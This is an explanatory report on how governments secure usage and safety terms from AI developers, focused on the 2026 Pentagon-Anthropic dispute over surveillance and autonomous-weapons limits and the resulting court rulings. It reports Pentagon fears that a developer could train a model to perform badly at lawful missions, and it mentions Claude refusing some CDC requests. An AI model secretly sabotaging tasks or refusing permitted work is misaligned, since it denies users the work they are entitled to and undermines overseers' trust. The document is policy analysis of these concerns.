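# How governments get safety and usage terms from AI developers: contracts, purchasing rules and exclusion

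## What governments ask for and what means they have

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI develop large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can write, summarise, program and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on their own. Civilian agencies use the models for paperwork and code, while armed forces and intelligence services use them to sift documents and analyse threats. Governments both regulate these companies and buy from them, and in both roles they want promises from them. Legislation is one way to get those promises, but it is usually slow. Officials also ask, bargain, write conditions into public purchases, and exclude companies.

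Governments' requests vary, and can cover usage terms or safety commitments. A usage term is a rule on what the customer may do with an AI system. For example, Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers to surveil people without their consent, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). A safety commitment is a promise by the developer about its own conduct, such as how it tests a model, secures it or reports incidents. When Anthropic announced its first direct agreement with the Pentagon in 2025, it named "rigorous safety testing" as part of its commitment to responsible deployment.

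The distinction matters because it settles who can cheat. The customer can break a usage term, and on a classified network the developer may never find out. Only the developer can break a safety commitment, and there it is the government that may not find out. (A promise of "rigorous" testing that names no test is also rather hard to break.)

### Four means, in order of force

Governments' means become more forceful as a company's consent matters less. The mildest is the voluntary commitment. The company writes the promise or signs one that officials have drafted or discussed with it, and only signatories take on a duty. If the government has bought nothing, it usually has no contract to enforce, so a company that breaks its word mostly suffers damage to its reputation, unless another law, such as one on deceptive trade practices, covers the false statement. Companies still have reasons to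 cooperate, including the chance to influence the wording. Anthropic joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which companies worked with the US government on safety research and evaluation methods, well before it had a direct contract with the Pentagon.

A negotiated contract ties payment to agreed terms. Both parties draft it, and it binds only them, so a competitor may get quite different terms a month later. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, by the Oxford policy scholar Brianna Rosen, describes one example, OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly combines restrictions on mass domestic surveillance with arrangements for how OpenAI delivers and supervises its models, including security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. If one party breaches a contract, the other can use the ordinary remedies of contract law, such as ending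 the deal or claiming damages. The US government also commonly reserves the right to terminate "for convenience", which lets it end a contract even when the vendor has done nothing wrong, while a vendor has to negotiate for any comparable right.

A government sets a purchasing condition without negotiating and applies it to every seller, who can accept it or go without the business. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. That language lets the government use a system for any purpose the law permits, even if the vendor's own rules forbid it.

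President Trump backed the same idea with a penalty in June 2026, in a memorandum to the national security agencies known as NSPM-11. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says it orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the order covers companies that limit government use repeatedly, in which case a single objection would not end a vendor's contract. Governments can also use purchasing conditions to require more of sellers. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security keeps requirements on testing, risk management and transparency in its rules for acquiring AI.

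A government can exclude a developer without any agreement, and the scope of the exclusion matters. The narrowest form is to stop buying. In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) noted that everyone, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to do this. Exclusion from a supply chain goes further, because it also keeps a company's products out of what other contractors deliver. The US statute for this, 10 U.S.C. 3252, addresses foreign threats to defence systems, and Rosen gives the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as the typical target. In March 2026 the Pentagon used the statute against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two usage restrictions.

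The broadest measure is exclusion from a national market, where a regulator orders a product offline and private customers lose it too. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in the spring of 2023. The regulator may list changes that would end the ban, which makes the suspension a demand as well as a punishment.

An exclusion order often takes effect without the company having promised anything. When the order bars a company's product from government supply chains, other firms must not use the product, and a contractor that keeps using it risks losing its government work. When the order bars the company from a market, the company itself must stay out and usually faces a fine if it doesn't.

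These means also work together. An official who can threaten exclusion tends to get a better contract, and a term that one vendor conceded in negotiation can later become a condition for all vendors.

### How the US military buys a commercial model

A defence purchase of a language model has several layers, and any of them can contain a limit on use. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and to Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office may spend up to that amount on each award but is not obliged to. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that spending would reach the combined total only if the office exercised all its options on all four contracts.

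Anthropic's award was a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", under which the company would first work out possible uses with the department and eventually design a prototype service for it. Agreements of this type fall outside the standard federal procurement rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. The Pentagon has a practical reason to like them, because they suit what AI companies want from a contract. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at these companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred quick, flexible and negotiable deals to fixed requirements. Negotiation also gives vendors room to include their own terms,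 though the Pentagon probably valued other features more.

AI developers set out their terms in a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Anthropic has a general policy for all customers and an addendum for government that removes some of its restrictions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows this tailoring where the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives the standard example: selected agencies may use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. The restrictions have changed over time. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let defence customers conduct cyber operations with Claude as long as a human stayed in the loop.

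A model may still refuse a task that the contract permits. Besides the usage policy, the public version of Claude has training meant to make it follow human values, as well as safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time. Anthropic therefore built separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, which can analyse top secret documents and are less prone to refuse military requests. What a customer can do thus depends on both the contract and the developer's safety stack, meaning the model's trained refusals and the filters and monitoring around it.

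A model usually reaches defence users through a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, or through an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into larger systems. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has done this for Claude on classified networks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, eight months before Anthropic had its own agreement with the CDAO. Palantir is also the main route by which Claude reaches the British Ministry of Defence, according to Rosen. A usage term therefore has to pass through a chain of contracts, from developer to integrator to agency, and a change at the developer's end can disrupt users further down the chain.

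### Either side may want the limit

Governments sometimes want more restrictions than a developer offers, as when a regulator suspends a chatbot, and sometimes fewer, as the Pentagon recently has. The Pentagon argues that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the law, and that a private supplier that forbids certain uses is vetoing those decisions without authority. Anthropic wants to keep two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argues that a developer knows what it has and has not tested, and that surveillance law predates tools that can analyse data on today's scale. Both arguments have force, but the Pentagon's depends on the law and officials' own rules covering the dangerous cases.

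Some of those internal rules look strict but can be waived. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. But MeriTalk reports that the department recently revised the directive containing this ban, and its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in it, including the bans on particular uses. Internal policy in general is weaker than a statute, which the officer could not waive, and the most important American rule on autonomous weapons has the same weakness.

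### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It sets conditions for building and fielding autonomous weapons but does not ban them. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, one formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

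The central requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 text, like the old one, does not explain what this phrase means. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording was unchanged and that American diplomats had long made it a centrepiece of their position at the United Nations. Reviewers look for this judgment in the planning and use of the weapon, so the phrase does not obviously require a person to approve each shot.

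Most of the directive's bite is in its review procedure. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approval is necessary again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research chief. They verify, among other things, that:

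- the weapon completes its engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, and otherwise breaks off or seeks further input from the operator;
- the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- there are plans for realistic testing before development, and results from it before fielding;
- engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
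- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, vessels or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

Those exceptions matter more for language models than the rule does. A weapon system that finds and ranks possible targets but leaves the choice to an operator counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. Analytical software that is not part of a weapon system does not need that review either. Rosen argues that neither law nor policy has properly dealt with this kind of AI, which armies already use to support decisions and generate targets.

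The directive is also department policy, not a statute. A deputy secretary approved it, and the department can rewrite or cancel it without Congress. By June 2026, Crowell & Moring expected an update soon. The directive also does not bind the rest of the government. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that it leaves out the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" because Directive 3000.09 exists is therefore relying on a text its customer controls, unless the contract copies the wording or fixes the version.

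Less binding documents are followed less reliably. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the unit that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

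### Six questions for every case

Six questions help in assessing terms between a government and an AI developer: who wanted the limit, what leverage each side had, what text resulted, who checks compliance, what remedy follows a breach, and what rule remained afterwards. Terms are often strong on some of these points and weak on others. Firm-sounding terms may be worth less than modest ones if nobody checks compliance with them.

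In July 2025, Anthropic wanted limits on the Pentagon's use of its model. Its leverage was that the model, by the company's account, became the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, although the Pentagon had signed contracts with three competitors at the same ceiling. The limits were in Anthropic's usage policy and its government addendum, which the company says ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The weak point was checking compliance. Anthropic told the court that its policy gives it no special ability to oversee government operations. The company offered this as proof that it could not interfere, but it also suggests that Anthropic would have had trouble detecting a violation. If it had found one, its most practical remedy would probably have been to stop supplying the model, which would have hurt both parties. The Pentagon accepted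 Anthropic's restrictions that summer, but by the following January it had ordered contract language that would not allow any vendor to impose them.

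## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon recorded no trouble with Anthropic's restrictions for most of 2025. Military users had access to Claude Gov through partner companies from March of that year. The fullest account of the undisputed facts is in Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the ruling, by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for government customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, along with some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

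With those prohibitions in place, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they traded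 draft contract language for three months.

Meanwhile, Hegseth made the demand general in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Its "any lawful use" order had a deadline of 8 July. In the same passage, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

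The rest of the memorandum would not have reassured a supplier worried about autonomous weapons. One project was to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth also created a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by statute, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

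### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that the company accepted "98% or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted, which is presumably an impression rather than a count. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, named the two that he still refused:

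- mass domestic surveillance, although he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work;
- fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when they select and engage targets, although he supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine.

Michael has since described a longer list, saying in November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account, in which the military was already using Claude for operational planning and only two exceptions remained. Michael may have meant the company's older or standard terms.

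Amodei's reason for the weapons limit was mostly technical. He told CBS News that language models are unpredictable in ways nobody has solved, and he considered them nowhere near reliable enough to fire weapons without human involvement. He also worried about who would oversee a large force of drones with no soldiers deciding whom to shoot. But he did not rule such weapons out permanently, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but by his account it did not accept.

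The surveillance limit had more to do with the law. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record usually reveals little, and before AI it was impractical to analyse them all. A capable model can combine the records into a picture of each person's life across a whole population. Amodei conceded that some of this is legal but argued that the law had not caught up. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

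The weapons argument is easier for a supplier to make than the surveillance argument. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, and sellers of all kinds decline to vouch for uses their products cannot handle. The weapons objection would also weaken as models improved. On surveillance, Anthropic wanted a contract to forbid something that Congress allows.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and Hegseth said "unelected tech executives" should not determine what the military does. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it for every agency and vendor at once. A limit in one company's contract binds only that company's customer, and the company can rewrite it at renewal.

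Even a narrow limit could matter at a critical moment, because someone has to decide whether an operation amounts to "mass" surveillance or whether a weapon is "fully" autonomous, and a supplier with a usage policy will have its own opinion. A senior official told Gold (2026), in *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*, that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic could regard that as a concession, since it was offering to make exceptions, but a commander would probably see it as having to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation.

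Michael's other example was a remark to a contractor by an unnamed Anthropic executive, who had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The appeals court wrote that the remark raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, in a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and the government does not dispute this. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

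The argument most specific to AI is about the military's dependence on Anthropic. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but once a model is deployed, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. By late March the government had moved to a better argument. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude as a complete replacement instead of patching the old one like ordinary software, and Hegseth's January strategy calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon would therefore keep installing new models that nobody can fully inspect, from a company that objects to some lawful missions and could train a new version to perform badly at them.

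Michael made the same argument about contractors, warning in Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'* that a developer's policy preferences are "baked into the model" and could leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour. If a manufacturer designs weapons with Claude, and Claude is reluctant to help, the Pentagon could end up with worse weapons even though it never bought the model itself.

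There was some evidence that a developer's training can interfere with a government's work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Testing partly addresses the worry about updates, though tests can miss things. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Michael's risk assessment did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company, and two courts later disagreed about that.

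### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Heck's description of the meeting is undisputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest the model was unsafe or insecure. But he said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

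Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

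Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable. Both descriptions can be true, since a military has more reason to worry about an unreliable supplier when it needs the product more. But the remedies still conflict, because a department that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force Anthropic to keep training its models.

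Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and promised to help with the change. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform, for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

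A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", but that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

### From the announcement to the formal notice

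Press accounts give several dates for the designation, because the announcement, the decision and the notice fell on different days:

- On Friday 27 February, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation.
- On Monday 2 March, Michael produced a four-page memorandum that contained the government's reasons.
- On Tuesday 3 March, Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713.
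- On Wednesday 4 March, Anthropic received a letter, dated the day before, about the designation under Section 3252.
- On Thursday 5 March, the Pentagon confirmed the notification to reporters, as in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Amodei (2026) responded to the letter and to Section 3252 on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He did not mention Section 4713, although the designation under that statute has proved more durable.

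Michael's memorandum listed several reasons why Anthropic's "risk level" had risen. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had allegedly wanted an approval role in operations, and had questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract allowed. Michael also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which gave Anthropic evidence for its claim of retaliation.

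Negotiations continued for at least a day after the designation. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 27 February CBS News' interviewer had told Amodei that the Pentagon claimed to have agreed to his two restrictions in principle. If it had, the disagreement by then was largely about their wording. Later on 4 March the press published an internal post in which Amodei had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. He apologised for its tone the next day, and Michael announced on X that there was no active negotiation. The leak may have helped end the talks, but this is a guess based on the timing.

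### What the ban did in practice

Civilian agencies moved fastest. On 27 February the GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. Within days the Treasury had taken the models off its systems, Homeland Security was setting up firewall blocks, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders. The Federal Housing Finance Agency also announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 designation remained in place.

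The effect on contractors was less clear. Hegseth's post would have barred any company with a military contract from buying from Anthropic or selling to it. The formal letter was much narrower and concerned the use of Anthropic's products in certain national security systems. Amodei read it as covering Claude only "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. Gold reported that Microsoft's lawyers similarly concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to everyone except the department.

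Accounts also differ on what contractors had to certify. The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reported that they had to certify that they do not use Claude. Outlook Business reported that the certification covered only Pentagon projects. The narrower version fits National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, which describes an order prohibiting contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

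Even that is difficult to comply with. Claude may be part of a subcontractor's software, or may have written some of the code in a product the contractor has already delivered. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on such cases. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors still face certifications, reporting duties and orders to remove Anthropic's products, and should look for indirect uses as well as direct ones. The Pentagon thus leaves much of the checking to contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that a contractor that gets it wrong risks violating its contract.

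Some companies went further than the letter required. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. The president's order covered that agency, but Section 3252 gives the defence secretary no power over it.

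The Pentagon itself could not stop using Claude so quickly. Claude had been part of recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, and an analyst expected its removal to be "painful". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 5 March Amodei offered to supply the models at nominal cost, with continuing support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government permitted.

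The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's AI during a war while it looked for a replacement. A military can sensibly do this with a tool it distrusts, but the wartime use suggests that officials did not expect Anthropic to sabotage anything in the meantime. The chief information officer's 180 days ended on 1 September. Nine days later, Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported Michael's figure that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic, which implies that a tenth remained.

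### The Mythos talks

In April the government began to discuss a different Anthropic model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. This makes it useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use the model for cyber defence. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive".

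According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if the reports are right, one Pentagon agency was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing the old ones.

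Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which officials were handling across the whole government because of its particular ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. This distinction has some merit. A government that wants to repair its software before an enemy exploits it may need the best available tool, whoever makes it, and using Mythos this way does not require Anthropic to give up either of its limits. But the distinction does little to reconcile the use of Mythos with the claim that the company might secretly corrupt its models, because a corrupted model would be at least as dangerous in the hands of people securing government networks. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

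### How matters stood in November 2026

Administration officials differed publicly over the ban. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on 3 September that Michael had reaffirmed it after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By then Lin had ruled against the Section 3252 designation. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported that Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon in October.

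On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Reuters. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day.

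On 20 November Michael appeared on CNBC again and said that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks" because the company's terms of service forbid things that the Pentagon and defence contractors need. He added that a federal appeals court had confirmed the risk. That is true of the Section 4713 designation, but he did not mention the California ruling against the other designation. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for some other uses. The Pentagon and Anthropic had still not agreed on any contract language about the two limits.

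## What the courts said about excluding a vendor over its usage terms

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts on 9 March 2026. Hegseth had designated the company under two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713. Congress requires disputes about Section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's post on X in Judge Lin's trial court in California. Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything in August, but the D.C. Circuit rejected all of the company's arguments in September. Both cases concerned Anthropic's refusal of the same contract term, and much of the difference between the rulings comes from a few words in the statutes.

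### Section 3252 and Section 4713

Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the Northern District of California, gives the history of Section 3252. Congress passed the original provision in 2010 because legislators feared that a global market in information technology had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

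Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to agency heads in general. Its definition of a supply chain risk is broader, as the D.C. Circuit explained.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
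| Which technology | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons | Information technology that the statute covers, with no requirement of an adversary behind the risk |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance, but committees of Congress must receive an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| Effect of urgency | No special rule in the statute; Lin held that the Constitution still requires advance notice unless there is real urgency | The agency head may delay notice temporarily, but must give it as soon as practicable |
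| What an order can reach | The company's role as contractor or subcontractor on those systems | The agency's contracts with the company, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Who reviews it | A federal trial court, in Anthropic's case | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days of notice |

Under either statute, an official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". This protection matters to suppliers because a government can usually just stop buying from a company it distrusts.

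Lin thought Congress had left advance notice out of Section 3252 because it was thinking of hostile foreign suppliers, which generally lack due process rights. Congress relied instead on checks inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

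### Retaliation for speech

Lin's order of 26 March, which also blocked Hegseth's post, was a preliminary injunction, a measure that preserves the existing situation while a case continues. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to move to other AI providers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. By August the government had complied for five months, and Lin noted that it had not identified any harm from doing so.

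Her ruling of 27 August was a summary judgment, which a judge can grant when the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters to the outcome. It rested mainly on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

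The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that Anthropic's statements were part of a contract negotiation and therefore not protected speech. Lin disagreed, relying partly on a Supreme Court case about public-sector unions. Employee benefits are a matter of public concern even though unions and states bargain over them, and she thought the same was true of limits on military AI.

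Lin relied heavily on officials' own writing in assessing their motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post announcing the designation, and Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. Hegseth had also announced the punishment before his department began the formal process, which Lin thought made little sense unless the aim was to make a public example of Anthropic.

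The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It had a decent argument, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without the company being excluded, and the exclusion came only after Anthropic rejected "all lawful uses". Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security problem. Supply chain risk did not come up until the dispute was public.

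Lin also used a government filing against the government. The Pentagon had written that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided exclusion by accepting the term.

This evidence is strong but not conclusive. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism of the Pentagon and a final refusal of its term, so the date alone cannot show which of the two provoked the response. The government's filing shows that it had concerns beyond the refusal, but an official can distrust a supplier for reasons other than its speech. The insults are harder to attribute to such reasons, because Hegseth put them in the same post as the order.

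As a fallback, the government argued for a more lenient test from *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a public employee. Courts give the government more room to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had gone well beyond the role of a customer by permanently barring Anthropic from every agency and telling private companies to stop dealing with the company.

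She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too, because nobody had shown why agencies with no national security role needed to drop Claude. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer on whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

### Notice and access to deployed models

Anthropic also won on due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of a fair procedure. No company has a general right to a government contract, but the government must follow a fair procedure when it both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit had applied this principle to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several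 billion dollars.

Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its terms but did not see the factual case for calling it a security risk until after it had sued. The government argued that the company could ask for reconsideration or go to court after the decision. Courts accept a hearing that comes only after the decision in emergencies, such as when advance warning would let a suspected terrorist group move its money. Lin found no comparable urgency. The Pentagon controlled when it would install any future version of Claude, so it could have heard from Anthropic first.

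A hearing might well have changed the decision. The main risk in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic would interfere with a deployed model. Anthropic has no means of doing so, and the government offered no evidence that it does.

On 17 March Michael was still telling the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off. He dropped the claim a week later, and the government eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". The government also did not claim to have found any tampering when it audited the Claude models it already had.

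Giving a supplier a chance to respond also helps the government, since Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in the abandoned claim before Hegseth relied on it. The mistake does not show that new versions are safe.

### Limits on the secretary's power

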